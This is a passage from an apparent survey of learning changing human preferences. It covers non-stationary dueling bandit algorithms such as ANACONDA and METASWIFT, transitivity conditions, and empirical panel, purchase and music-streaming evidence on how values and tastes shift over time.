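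Kleine Buening and Saha's ANACONDA did the same for comparisons. It starts with every option in a "good" set, and in each round it compares two of them at random. When one option has beaten another over some stretch of rounds by more than chance would explain, ANACONDA drops the loser. A dropped option may later become the favourite, so at random times ANACONDA starts a replay, a short period in which every option is eligible again. Replays can also expose weaknesses in the options still in the good set. When that set is empty, ANACONDA discards its data and starts again.

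Replays add regret because they bring back bad options, so the schedule has to limit how often they happen. A replay of length m (2, 4, 8 and so on) begins with probability 1/√(m · n), where n is the number of rounds since the last restart. Over n rounds this produces about 2√(n/m) replays of each length, or about 25 replays of 64 rounds and three of 4,096 in the first 10,000 rounds. If nothing has changed, a replay adds about √m regret, ignoring the number of options, so the replays of each length add about 2√n in total. Since there are only about log n lengths, replays multiply the ordinary regret from learning by at most a logarithmic factor.

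ANACONDA's full bound is

c · (log T)³ · K · √((S + 1)T),

where S counts changes of the best option and c is a constant. For T = 10,000, (log T)³ is about 780. Even if c were 1, the bound for the single jump would be lower than the largest loss any system could suffer only after about 100 billion rounds. The factor K is also larger than the ideal √K, because ANACONDA learns about all pairs of options separately.

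### Significant shifts

In *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, Suk and Kpotufe (2021) proposed a count of changes that ignores near-ties. Kleine Buening and Saha use a version of this count for comparisons, as do Suk and Agarwal (2023) in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*

In round t, option a falls short of the best option i*ₜ by Pₜ(i*ₜ, a) − ½. An option becomes unsafe once these shortfalls add up to at least √(Kn) over some run of n consecutive rounds, which is roughly what a learner would lose anyway in n rounds with fixed preferences. A significant shift occurs in the first round by which every option has become unsafe, and the sums then restart from zero. As long as one option remains safe, a system could have kept offering it without losing much, however often the best option changed.

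With two options, an option that falls short by 0.15 per round becomes unsafe when its total shortfall over n rounds, 0.15n, reaches √(2n), which takes 89 rounds. In the single-jump case, B is unsafe by round 89 and A is unsafe 89 rounds after the jump, so there is one significant shift, in about round 5,089.

Under even drift, A's shortfall grows from zero after the midpoint, and A becomes unsafe around round 6,960. The run that makes it unsafe is about 1,300 rounds long, the same as the window in the slow-drift model, because both lengths balance drift against noise. Under alternation, a stretch of 99 rounds is just long enough to make one option unsafe, so each significant shift takes two stretches. In the near-tie, neither option becomes unsafe.

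The next table gives each count, with the resulting bound in brackets.

| Person | All changes | Changes of the best option | Significant shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 1 (200) | 1 (200) | 1 (200) |
| Even drift | 9,999 (14,142) | 1 (200) | 1 (200) |
| Alternation | 100 (1,421) | 100 (1,421) | 50 (1,010) |
| Near-tie | 9,999 (14,142) | 9,999 (14,142) | 0 (141) |

Significant shifts also explain why the variation bound is often too pessimistic. For every option to become unsafe within n rounds, preferences must move by at least about √(K/n). A variation budget of V therefore allows at most about V^(2/3) · (T/K)^(1/3) significant shifts. This limit is 8 for the jump and the drift, 165 for the alternation and 79 for the near-tie, while the true numbers are 1, 50 and 0. Putting these limits into the formula for significant shifts gives the variation bounds in the first table. Suk's result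 for META under smooth drift rests on a similar argument, because META tracks significant shifts.

An algorithm that tracks significant shifts does about as well as one designed for slow drift or sudden switches, apart from logarithmic factors, so the designer doesn't have to choose between the two models.

For comparisons, Suk and Agarwal built such an algorithm, METASWIFT, with a bound of order (log T)³ · √(K(L + 1)T), where L is the number of significant shifts. It uses the same kind of random replays as ANACONDA but avoids learning about every pair. In each round, METASWIFT compares one option, the candidate, with another drawn at random from the remaining options. An option becomes the new candidate if it would clearly have beaten the candidates used over some stretch of rounds.

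Suk and Agarwal tested METASWIFT in simulations with ten options and 50,000 rounds. The best option beat the second-best two-thirds of the time, and each change reshuffled the ranking at random. The table shows average regret over 50 runs.

| Method | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Interleaved Filtering, which assumes fixed preferences | 140 | 14,142 |
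| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

(The 14,142 here matches the bound in the earlier tables by coincidence.)

Four changes raised METASWIFT's regret by only 10%, so most of its regret probably comes from continual checking. Its regret was about 2,900 higher than Interleaved Filtering's when preferences stayed the same and about 10,800 lower when they changed four times. If these were the only two possibilities, METASWIFT would be the better choice whenever the chance of change was above about 21%.

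### Low static and dynamic regret at the same time

A designer might also want to keep the adversarial model's guarantee of low static regret in case preferences are mostly stable. In *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, Qian and Wei (2026) examined whether one algorithm can achieve the best rate for both static and dynamic regret. They studied systems that offer one option per round and observe its loss.

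The difficulty is deciding how often to test options that look bad. If preferences change S times in T rounds, a system has to test these options in about √(S/T) of the rounds to keep dynamic regret near √(ST). With 100 changes in 10,000 rounds, that is 10% of rounds. To keep static regret near √T, it can test them in only about 1/√T of the rounds, or 1%.

If the person reacts to the system, no algorithm can resolve this conflict. In Qian and Wei's proof, one option has a constant, middling value. The other is usually worse, but occasionally becomes much better when the system is unlikely to test it. It turns bad again as soon as the system tries it, so the system loses value by testing it and never benefits. Someone who loses interest in a band as soon as an app recommends it behaves a little like this. Qian and Wei show that if static regret is of order √T, dynamic regret must be at least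 of order S√T. For 100 changes, that is ten times the best rate for dynamic regret alone.

If preferences change independently of what the system does, the conflict can disappear. When a neglected option has become much better, a system that finds it does better than any fixed option would, and this gain offsets the loss from the extra tests. The system can test less without harm when no neglected option has improved. Qian and Wei designed an algorithm that balances the two cases and achieves both rates. However, their proof requires noise-free results and a known S, and neither condition holds for people's choices.

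A designer can't always tell which guarantee to aim for. A stable person whose answers are disturbed up to S/2 times, for several rounds each time, produces the same record as a person whose preferences change up to S − 1 times.

### Why significant shifts can be impossible to track

METASWIFT's guarantee requires conditions on the choice probabilities that always hold for two options but can fail for three or more. Suk and Agarwal proved that without these conditions, regret can be proportional to T even when a person's preferences never undergo a significant shift.

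In the proof, a person has one of two moods in each round, and a coin toss decides which. The number ε is less than 1/√T.

| Choice probability | First mood | Second mood |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | ½ + ε | ½ − ε |
| B over C | ½ + ε | ½ − ε |
| A over C | 1 | 0 |

A is the best option in the first mood and C in the second, and each loses ½ in about half of all rounds. B is never more than ε behind the best option, so a system that always offered B would lose less than 100 over 10,000 rounds. B stays safe throughout, so there are no significant shifts.

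The system can't learn that B is safe because, averaged over the two moods, the person picks each member of any pair exactly half the time. A system that guessed B would do badly with another person, whose answers look the same but for whom B and C have swapped roles. Suk and Agarwal show that any algorithm has a regret of at least T/8 with at least one such person, which is 1,250 over 10,000 rounds. The bound for three options and no significant shifts would be about 173.

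This doesn't contradict ANACONDA's bound, which is too high to be informative when the best option changes in about half of all rounds, as it does here. Few people reverse their tastes at random from one choice to the next, but a system that pools users without telling them apart may get successive answers from people with opposite tastes.

### The two conditions

Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that the person pick A over C at least as reliably as they pick A over B or B over C:

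P(A, C) ≥ max{P(A, B), P(B, C)}.

The stochastic triangle inequality limits how much larger P(A, C) can be:

P(A, C) − ½ ≤ (P(A, B) − ½) + (P(B, C) − ½).

If the person picks A over B with probability 0.65 and B over C with probability 0.60, the two conditions together require P(A, C) to be between 0.65 and 0.75. METASWIFT needs both conditions because the current best option is always unknown. It has to compare each option with the candidate instead, and the conditions ensure that the results also provide information about the best option.

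Choices between holidays can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Someone might pick a week in Rome with free breakfast over the same week without it 99% of the time, and Rome without breakfast over a week in Paris 52% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, they would then pick Rome with breakfast over Paris at least 99% of the time. But a free breakfast hardly matters in a choice between two cities, so the true figure may be closer to 53%.

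Preferences about sugar in coffee can violate the stochastic triangle inequality. Suppose a person who dislikes sweet coffee can hardly taste the difference between 10 and 12 grams of sugar, or between 12 and 14, and picks the less sweet cup 52% of the time in each case. The inequality allows them to pick 10 grams over 14 at most 54% of the time. If a 4-gram difference is easy to taste, the true figure could be 70%. The two moods in Suk and Agarwal's proof have the same structure as this example, with two barely noticeable differences that add up to a very large one. Their second pair of moods satisfies the triangle inequality but violates strong stochastic transitivity, and it leads to the same impossibility.

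The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. For example, two steps of 0.62 in score each give a choice probability of 0.65, and the whole distance gives 0.78, which is between the required 0.65 and 0.80. Kleine Buening and Saha write that both conditions hold whenever the choice probability is a symmetric, increasing function of the difference between two scores. This is true of strong stochastic transitivity but not always of the triangle inequality. The coffee drinker's choices also depend only on a difference and increase with it, yet they violate the inequality.

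### Do people's choices satisfy them?

There is a lot of evidence that people violate strong stochastic transitivity. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews experiments that presented the same pairs of options repeatedly to estimate choice probabilities. In two studies of gambles, 25% and 26% of sets of three options violated the condition. When participants chose which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour, the figure was 46%. Some of these violations may be due to chance, since the studies estimated each probability from a limited number of choices.

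But the violations also follow a pattern that chance would not produce. One experiment used three gambles with almost the same average payout:

- A: a 29% chance of $3
- B: a 5% chance of $17.50
- C: a 9% chance of $9.70.

Participants picked A over B with probability 0.59 and B over C with probability 0.72, so they should have picked A over C with probability 0.72 or more. They did so with probability 0.51. According to Rieskamp and colleagues, people pay more attention to features that differ between options. B and C offer similarly small chances of winning, so the larger prize makes B look much better. A differs from B and C in both chance and prize, which makes those comparisons harder. The result has the same cause as the holiday example, and it satisfies the triangle inequality.

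Such violations don't require strange preferences. In *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues (2018) simulated a person who compares two gambles repeatedly, with a slightly different attitude to risk each time, until confident enough to choose. The simulated person chose an 80% chance of 40 over a sure 27 in 97% of cases, and a 25% chance of 180 over a sure 27 in 66%. Against a sure 31, the order reversed, to 11% and 42%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires one of the two gambles to be chosen at least as often as the other against every sure amount. The simulated person violated this even though each attitude to risk they drew on was consistent.

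Cycles like the one among the pizza eaters are a more serious problem for a learning system, because they can leave it with no best option. Navarro-Martinez and colleagues note that Rieskamp and colleagues judged the evidence for cycles thin. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) make a stronger case that cycles occur. They ran two experiments with repeated choices between lotteries. Participants violated the weaker form of transitivity, which rules out cycles, in 21% of the possible cases in one experiment and 15% in the other.

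Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to answer critics who have long attributed such results to noise. People usually decide slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is when noise can most easily reverse a choice. If noise caused the violations, most should include at least one slow decision. But 54% of the violations in one experiment and 90% in the other consisted entirely of fast decisions. A typical participant accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for small increases in the chance of winning, then gave up all of those increases at once for a much larger prize.

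Some critics also argue that people switch between several consistent rankings, none of which contains a cycle. This matters for theories of rationality, but it does not affect a learning system's guarantee, which depends only on the choice probabilities. Combined choices can form a cycle even when each ranking is consistent, as the pizza eaters' choices did.

Cycles may be less common outside lotteries. In one study from *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared their personal motives in pairs and could declare ties. About 60% were fully consistent, and the average rate of violations was 4%. But the students judged each pair only once, so the result isn't directly comparable with the lottery experiments.

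A designer can rely on METASWIFT's guarantee when there are only two options, or when the options differ mainly in one respect and people notice small differences, as they might with the length of a reply. Films, holidays and news stories differ in many ways, and choices between them are likely to violate strong stochastic transitivity. ANACONDA's bound still holds then, as long as each round has a best option, but it counts every change of the best option, including flips between near-ties.

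## What long-run studies show about values and attitudes

How well a system can learn people's preferences depends on how much those preferences change, which has to be measured and can't be derived mathematically. The best evidence comes from panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions for years or decades. Most of the questions are about values and attitudes, which influence choices, and don't ask people to choose between two options. From each study we need to know how much people changed, whether the change lasted and when it happened. Survey rounds are usually a year or more apart, so they are least informative about timing.

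### Settled dispositions and active updating

Suppose someone answers the same question in three surveys and changes their answer between the first and the second. In the third survey they may repeat the new answer or go back to the old one. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used this difference to compare two models of how people form their answers. Under active updating, a person starts from the previous answer and adds the effect v of anything that has happened since:

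yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ.

Under settled dispositions, a person has a fixed tendency U, formed before the study began, and passing influences push each answer away from it:

yₜ = U + vₜ.

An influence carries over into every later answer under active updating, but affects only one answer under settled dispositions. People with settled dispositions can still answer inconsistently, but their answers scatter around the same point.

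The models also differ in how to predict the third answer. If people update, the second answer is the best guide and the first adds nothing. If they are settled, both earlier answers are equally informative. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

predicted y₃ = α + β · [φ · y₂ + (1 − φ) · y₁].

A φ of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and a φ closer to 1 indicates lasting change. β measures consistency and is zero if people answer at random.

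They applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed three groups of adults three times each between 2006 and 2014. For 75 of the questions, they found no evidence of lasting change. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all the changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have repeated the new answer in the third interview. But 147 did, 18 more than expected, so Kiley and Vaisey concluded that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed lasting change.

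That is probably an undercount, because the 257 also include the people who changed for good. If 37 people changed for good and half of the other 220 repeated their new answer, 147 people would have repeated it in total (37 + 110). The 37 would be 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change below 1% for most questions and at no more than 5% for any. Even if the true figures are twice as high, lasting change over two years was uncommon.

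People aged 30 or under showed more lasting change than older people on 14 questions and less on eight. For political outlook and trust in other people, there was evidence of lasting change only in the younger group.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) returned to the same questions with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each group of respondents separately, giving 536 datasets. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and a model of active updating in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive.

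Only three questions favoured active updating in every group: whether people read a newspaper, had a gun at home or went to bars. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. Active updating was most common for religious activities (50% of the data sets) and social activities (41%). Kiley and Vaisey suggest that habits like these last because other people help maintain them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there and so has a reason to keep going.

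### How much people change

Four years may be too short to see lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, addressed this by using 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries. Lersch modeled each person with their own straight-line trend, which could rise, fall or stay flat, instead of choosing between a fixed tendency and constant updating.

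In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) found that individual trends were the best fit for 297 of the measures, settled dispositions for 112 and active updating for none. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. (The standard deviation describes how widely people's answers differ, and about two-thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.) Lersch also found that answers fluctuate substantially from year to year.

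The two sides disagreed more about interpretation than about results. Kiley and Vaisey also found some lasting change on most questions, and Lersch also found that the change was small. Edelmann and colleagues point out that a large enough study will nearly always detect some change, so they propose measuring how much people change instead of whether they do.

They fitted Lersch's model to 609 questions from seven panels and divided the variation in the answers into three parts. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55% to 70% of it, and short-term fluctuation and error for 22% to 37%. Each person's own trend accounted for only 3% to 8%. Leaving out the fluctuation, they defined

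ω = variation from personal change / (variation from personal change + stable differences).

The median ω was 0.094 and the highest was 0.26. It exceeded 0.20 for about 6% of the questions, which tended to be about life satisfaction, personal finances, or political leaders and parties. It was very low for questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties. When Edelmann and colleagues left out each person's last interview, ω fell for most questions, so longer studies reveal more change.

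None of this distinguishes drift from jumps, because the model fits only straight lines. If someone's attitude jumps exactly halfway through a long panel, a sloping line still accounts for three-quarters of the variation in their answers, and the remaining quarter would be treated as fluctuation.

### Values in Germany and the Netherlands

Psychologists use "values" to mean the abstract ideals that people consider important in life, such as freedom or security. Shalom Schwartz's widely used theory sorts them into four groups. Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition, and openness to change covers independence and excitement. Self-enhancement covers success and power, and self-transcendence covers caring for others and the wider world. Many theorists have assumed that a person's values barely change after early adulthood.

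In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two German panels. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. The other followed 7,833 people from the general population from about age 21 to 45. In both panels, conservation and self-transcendence became more important with age, and self-enhancement became less important. Openness to change fell in the general population, but among the activists it dipped and then recovered.

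Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied a third panel of people aged 25 to 70. Universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and for nature) became more important at every age. The importance of achievement and stimulation (the wish for an exciting life) fell among younger adults and then levelled off.

The table shows the largest change in each panel's average. The last column divides that change by the standard deviation, so the panels are roughly comparable.

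| Panel | Years | Largest average change | Standard deviations per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| German activists | 18 | Conservation, up 0.49 on a nine-point scale | 0.21 |
| German population | 26 | Openness to change, down 0.43 on a four-point scale | 0.28 |
| Dutch population | 11 | Universalism, up 0.021 standard deviations a year | 0.21 |

Even the values that changed most took decades to shift by half a standard deviation. But some individuals changed more than the averages did. Among the activists, individual trends differed from the average trend by about 0.17 points every four years, or about 0.77 points over the whole study, which is more than the average change in any of the four groups of values. If the trends follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of the activists came to care less about conservation while the average rose.

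These differences in personal trends explained only 3% to 5.5% of the variation in the activists' answers, close to the typical share that Edelmann and colleagues found. Individual people can therefore change considerably even when differences in personal trends explain little of the variation.

In the general German population, values changed fastest between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. This may be partly because the survey measured conservation by asking how important it was to have a happy relationship and children, which people may well rate more highly when they start a family. The survey did not ask about values between 1995 and 2004, when much of this change took place, so someone whose values jumped in 1999 would look the same as someone who changed a little every year. Only 22% of the participants had answers spanning the whole period, so the averages at the start and end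 come partly from different people.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) used the same Dutch panel but included only the 1,599 people who answered all seven surveys on values between 2008 and 2020. It measured how closely people's rank order on each value matched between surveys. The average correlation was 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first and the last.

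If people had fixed values and answered with random error, the correlation between their answers would be the same however far apart the surveys were. If they answered without error and their values changed slowly, the correlation would start near 1 and fall as the gap grew. The observed correlations suggest slow change and a lot of error. If the correlation fades at a constant rate, these figures imply that people's underlying values have a correlation of about 0.98 from one year to the next.

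Values were least stable among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study. Over the 12 years, their average correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.47 among baby boomers. The importance of stimulation also fell faster among Millennials than in any older generation.

### Risk aversion and noisy answers

Economists often treat a person's attitude to risk as constant. Salamanca (2018), in *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences*, tested this with up to 15 years of answers from a Dutch household survey. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I want to be certain that my investments are safe". In Salamanca's model, a person's true risk aversion this year equals α times last year's, plus the effect of circumstances such as income and a new lasting influence. The survey answer equals true risk aversion plus random error.

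Salamanca finds that risk aversion and patience change slowly, with a yearly α of about 0.97 for risk aversion and 0.98 for patience. Over five years, that leaves a link of about 0.84 for risk aversion. A simple comparison of one year's answers with the next gives an α of only about 0.70, which would leave the old answers with almost no predictive value after five years (0.70⁵ is about 0.17). This estimate is too low because random error accounts for about 30% of the variation in the answers, and error in last year's answer makes the link look weaker than it is. Salamanca corrects for this by using the answers from two years ago to predict last year's, since the errors in the two years should be unrelated.

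These figures matter to the dispute about settled dispositions because slow drift in everyone could explain many of Kiley and Vaisey's estimates about as well as lasting change in a few people. If everyone's attitude drifted every year, with an α of 0.97 and 30% measurement error, three surveys taken two years apart would give a φ of about 0.57 in their equation. Most of their real estimates were between 0.5 and 0.6. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5. Their results are strong evidence against rapid lasting change, but weaker evidence against slow drift.

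### Looking for jumps

It is easier to see whether preferences changed suddenly around events with known dates, such as wars, elections and weddings. The clearest jump in the American data is in confidence in the leaders of the executive branch. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the 2008 and 2010 interviews. In the group interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, φ was 0.95, so the 2008 answers added almost nothing to the prediction for 2012. In the group interviewed all three times under Obama, φ was only 0.57.

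However, the question was about different people before and after the election. Someone who trusted Bush and distrusted Obama may have kept the same political preferences throughout. A learning system that recorded who was president could treat the two administrations as separate options, each with a constant choice probability.

Opinions on gay rights are better evidence that preferences themselves changed. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, at a time when Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of gay marriage. But the interviews were two years apart, which is too long to tell whether each person changed overnight or gradually, or to test the cusp model's prediction that an attitude drifts and then jumps.

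Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite research that found changes in values after migration, terrorist attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. They left the 2020 survey out of their own analysis in case the pandemic had affected the answers. According to Leijen and colleagues, studies of such events have typically measured people twice. Two measurements can show that values differ after an earthquake, but not whether the difference lasts or whether it began earlier. Some effects do seem to last, since Salamanca cites a study that found persistent changes in attitudes to risk after Japan's 2011 earthquake.

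Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that people gave universalism less priority when unemployment was higher. This effect may reverse when the economy recovers, which would make it a temporary change that many people go through at once.

*Personal Life Events and the Stability of Preferences* linked the preferences of Dutch workers to official records of marriage, divorce and parenthood. It measured preferences through people's descriptions of themselves and through tasks in which they could earn money. Recent marriage had some effect on social preferences in the tasks, but none on attitudes to risk or patience. Recently divorced people took fewer risks in the tasks and new parents took more, and both groups described themselves as more patient.

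These results don't suggest that a wedding or a birth overturns a person's preferences in general. They are also associations, so they may partly reflect differences between people who divorce or have children and people who don't. Education appears to have modest effects too. In research cited by Edelmann and colleagues, the largest effect came from completing a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences, which moved people's moral relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with having no degree. The fastest-moving values in the German and Dutch panels changed by about as much in a decade.

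Public opinion can also surge and then return to where it was. The settled dispositions model allows for this, because an event may push everyone's answers in the same direction in one survey without affecting the next. Vaisey and Kiley tested a stricter version, in which even the average answer stays the same. It fitted acceptably in 83% of their 536 data sets, so large surges were probably uncommon on the questions they studied. But the data would not show a surge that rose and faded between two interviews.

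The political scientists Page and Shapiro, whom Kiley and Vaisey quote, argued in 1992 that people have "real, stable, and sensible opinions" and change them in response to new information. On that view, a sudden event could produce a jump in opinion, while slowly changing living conditions would produce drift. Kiley and Vaisey's test would miss a jump that moved everyone by the same amount, because the constant α in their equation absorbs it.

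### Changing people and changing populations

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, the view was so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Such a change can happen because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement.

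Opinions on two issues can move in the same direction through different processes. Americans became much more favourable to both gay marriage and legal marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that many individuals changed their views on gay marriage, whereas cohort replacement accounted for most of the change on marijuana. Replacement also matters more for topics that people find hard to discuss (*Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*).

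In the Dutch panel, younger generations valued pleasure and comfort more than older ones did, but Leijen and colleagues found no change within any generation over 12 years. If this pattern continues, the population will on average value pleasure and comfort more, even if nobody's values change, because younger generations will replace older ones.

The effects of age and generation are hard to separate because a person's age and the current year together determine their year of birth. In the two Dutch studies, for example, Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the differences between younger and older people to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of them to age. Smallenbroek and Stanciu also found that individuals came to value pleasure and comfort slightly more over time, a change that Leijen and colleagues, who studied fewer people, did not detect.

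For a learning system, the distinction determines whose answers go out of date. Suppose every older user picks A over B with probability 0.65 and every younger user with probability 0.35. If younger users replace 2% of the original users each year, the pooled probability of choosing A falls from 0.65 to 0.59 in a decade. A system that pools everyone's answers has to adapt, but one that learns about each user separately can keep all its old data. The German activists show the opposite problem, where some people's values rise and others' fall, so the average can stay nearly flat while individual records become less accurate.

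### A rough variation budget for ten years

To compare these findings with the mathematical models, we have to convert changes in attitudes into changes in choice probability. None of the panels measured both, so we assume that a shift of one standard deviation in a value changes the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores by 1.

For example, universalism rose by 0.21 standard deviations per decade in the Dutch panel. If B is the option that appeals to universalism, A's initial lead of 0.62 in the running example falls to 0.41 over a decade. The probability of picking A falls from 0.65 to 0.60, so the variation budget V is about 0.05 per decade. The table shows the same conversion for two other findings.

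| Reported change | Standard deviations in ten years | Probability of picking A after ten years | V per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in Lersch's measures | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.016 |
| Universalism in the Dutch panel | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Typical size of a personal trend among the German activists | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.08 |

At the Dutch rate, the running example's fall from 0.65 to 0.35 would take about 59 years. If a system asks for one comparison a day, a decade has T = 3,650 rounds, and change hardly matters below 1/√T, or 0.017. The average change in Lersch's measures is just under that level. These budgets would roughly double if a one-standard-deviation shift changed the score difference by 2, and they would be close to zero for choices that have little to do with a person's values.

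They also assume that people move steadily in one direction, but V can be much larger for someone who wanders back and forth. In Salamanca's model, the lasting influences on risk aversion have a standard deviation of about 0.22 a year, so the average yearly movement is about 0.17. Over ten years, the movements add up to about 1.7 standard deviations, although people typically end only about 0.6 from where they began. With the same conversion, V is about 0.4 per decade.

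Even that figure depends on how often we measure. If risk aversion wanders at random, the total movement we recorded would be about 3.5 times as large with monthly measurements as with yearly ones. Annual surveys can therefore show how far people have moved after ten years, but they can't determine V for someone whose preferences wander between interviews.

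## What listening and buying records show about tastes

Music services and shop scanners record the date of every play and purchase, so their records are much better evidence of when tastes change than yearly surveys are. But what people play or buy depends on what they can get as well as what they want.

### Brands after a move

Many grocery brands sell far better in some American states than in others, so people who move between states provide a natural experiment. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2010) combined scanned purchases from October 2006 to October 2008 with a survey of where the shoppers had lived. The sample covered 38,098 households and 238 product categories, such as canned soup and cola.

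In each category, they counted purchases of the two best-selling brands and calculated the top brand's share. On average, this share differed by 0.11 between a mover's birth state and current state. To put all movers on one scale, they defined

relative share = (mover's share − birth state's share) / (current state's share − birth state's share),

using only people who still lived in their birth state to calculate the state figures. A mover with a relative share of 0 buys like the people who stayed behind, and one with a relative share of 1 buys like the new neighbours.

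People who had just moved had a relative share of about 0.62. The share took about 25 years to reach 0.8, and a gap was still measurable after 50 years. The initial jump was about the same at every age, but people who moved later in life adapted more slowly afterwards.

These figures compare different people who moved at different times. A smaller group moved during the two years of records, so Bronnenberg and colleagues could also follow the same people month by month. Before moving, these people bought much the same things as others in their birth state. Among the 111 who moved in the first year, the average relative share climbed steadily during that year and then levelled off at about 0.62. We would expect this pattern if each person's share jumped on a different date. If each had adjusted over many months, the average would have kept climbing well into the second year.

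The jump looks like good evidence for the switching model, but Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute it to supply. A mover has the same past experience the day before the move and the day after, while prices, advertising and shelf space all change. They attribute only the slow remainder, about 40% of the gap, to preference. In their model, the probability of buying the top brand is

y = α · μ + (1 − α) · k,

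where μ is the probability for someone with no past purchases under local conditions, and k is a weighted average of the person's own past purchases. They estimate that α is 0.62 and that a past year's purchases lose 2.6% of their weight annually, so the weight halves in about 26 years.

Suppose the person in the running example moves from a state where people pick A over B with probability 0.65 to one where they pick A with probability 0.35. The person's own probability of picking A drops to 0.46 on arrival and reaches 0.41 after 25 years. B becomes the best option on moving day, before preference in the authors' sense has had time to change. If the two states differ by 0.11, which is more typical, the person's probability shifts by about 0.07 on arrival and by only about 0.01 more over the first decade. A system that asked for one comparison a day could ignore a drift that small.

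Two checks support this account. For 52 pairs of newer brands, which appeared after the movers had left their old state, that state did not predict which brands they bought. It would have done so if movers were a different kind of shopper. Purchases of brands that people consume in company, such as beer and crisps, also adjusted less on arrival than purchases of other brands. They should have adjusted most if movers immediately copied their new neighbours, which would be closer to a sudden change of taste.

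The supply explanation is still partly an inference. Prices, displays and featured advertising together explained only 21% of the variation in brand shares between markets, by the stricter of two estimates, and Bronnenberg and colleagues had no data on shelf space.

### Music after a move

A streaming catalogue stays much the same when a listener moves within a country. So if grocery purchases jump after a move because the local supply is different, music listening should not jump in the same way.

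In *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity*, Way, Gil and colleagues (2019) used data on 16,445,318 Spotify listeners in the United States to test how moving affects musical taste. They grouped the 10,000 most-streamed artists into 200 genres and measured each listener's taste by how often they played each genre. They then paired 592,716 people who moved to another state in the summer of 2017 with people of the same gender and age group who stayed in the state the movers had left.

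In samples of 1,000 pairs per state, movers' tastes did not get significantly closer to those of their new state, or further from those of their old one, in the months after the move. Most differences between movers and stayers were no larger than the usual monthly fluctuation.

To study longer periods, Way and colleagues guessed where people used to live from where they spent Thanksgiving and Christmas. This gave them 469,935 pairs of movers and matched stayers. Of the movers, 64% had tastes closer to those of their presumed old state than to those of their current one. But 57.5% of movers had tastes closer to those of the current state than their matched stayers did, compared with an expected 50% if moving had no effect. This resembles the slow part of the change in brand choices, without the jump.

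The comparison with groceries is only suggestive because the two studies measured different things. Way and colleagues did not know when the presumed movers had moved, and some may not have moved at all, since some people spend holidays in states where they have never lived. Measuring taste by broad genre can also miss a switch from one artist to another. Still, Way and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the stability they found. They suggest that tastes might have changed more after a move thirty years earlier, because listeners then depended more on what was available locally.

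### When the preferred brand runs out

Hurricanes can force people to switch brands even when their tastes have not changed. In *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, Levine and Seiler (2022) studied bottled water purchases around 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017. Their main analysis covered 2,201 affected households that regularly bought water. As people stocked up, the share of brands their household had not bought in an earlier six-month period rose from 20% to 30%.

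If buying a brand creates a taste for it, some households that buy a replacement for their usual brand should keep buying the replacement. Levine and Seiler tested this with 1,430 households that bought water shortly before, during and shortly after a hurricane. Before the storm, 66.1% of the brands in a purchase matched the household's previous purchase. During the storm, the figure fell to 60.0%. On the first purchase afterwards, 68.2% matched the last purchase before the storm, so the switch reversed immediately. The data don't rule out a lasting drop of up to about half a percentage point.

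Levine and Seiler inferred that shelves were empty because spending rose a week before brand switching did, but they did not observe this directly. Bottled water is also an easy case, since many people may hardly notice the difference between brands.

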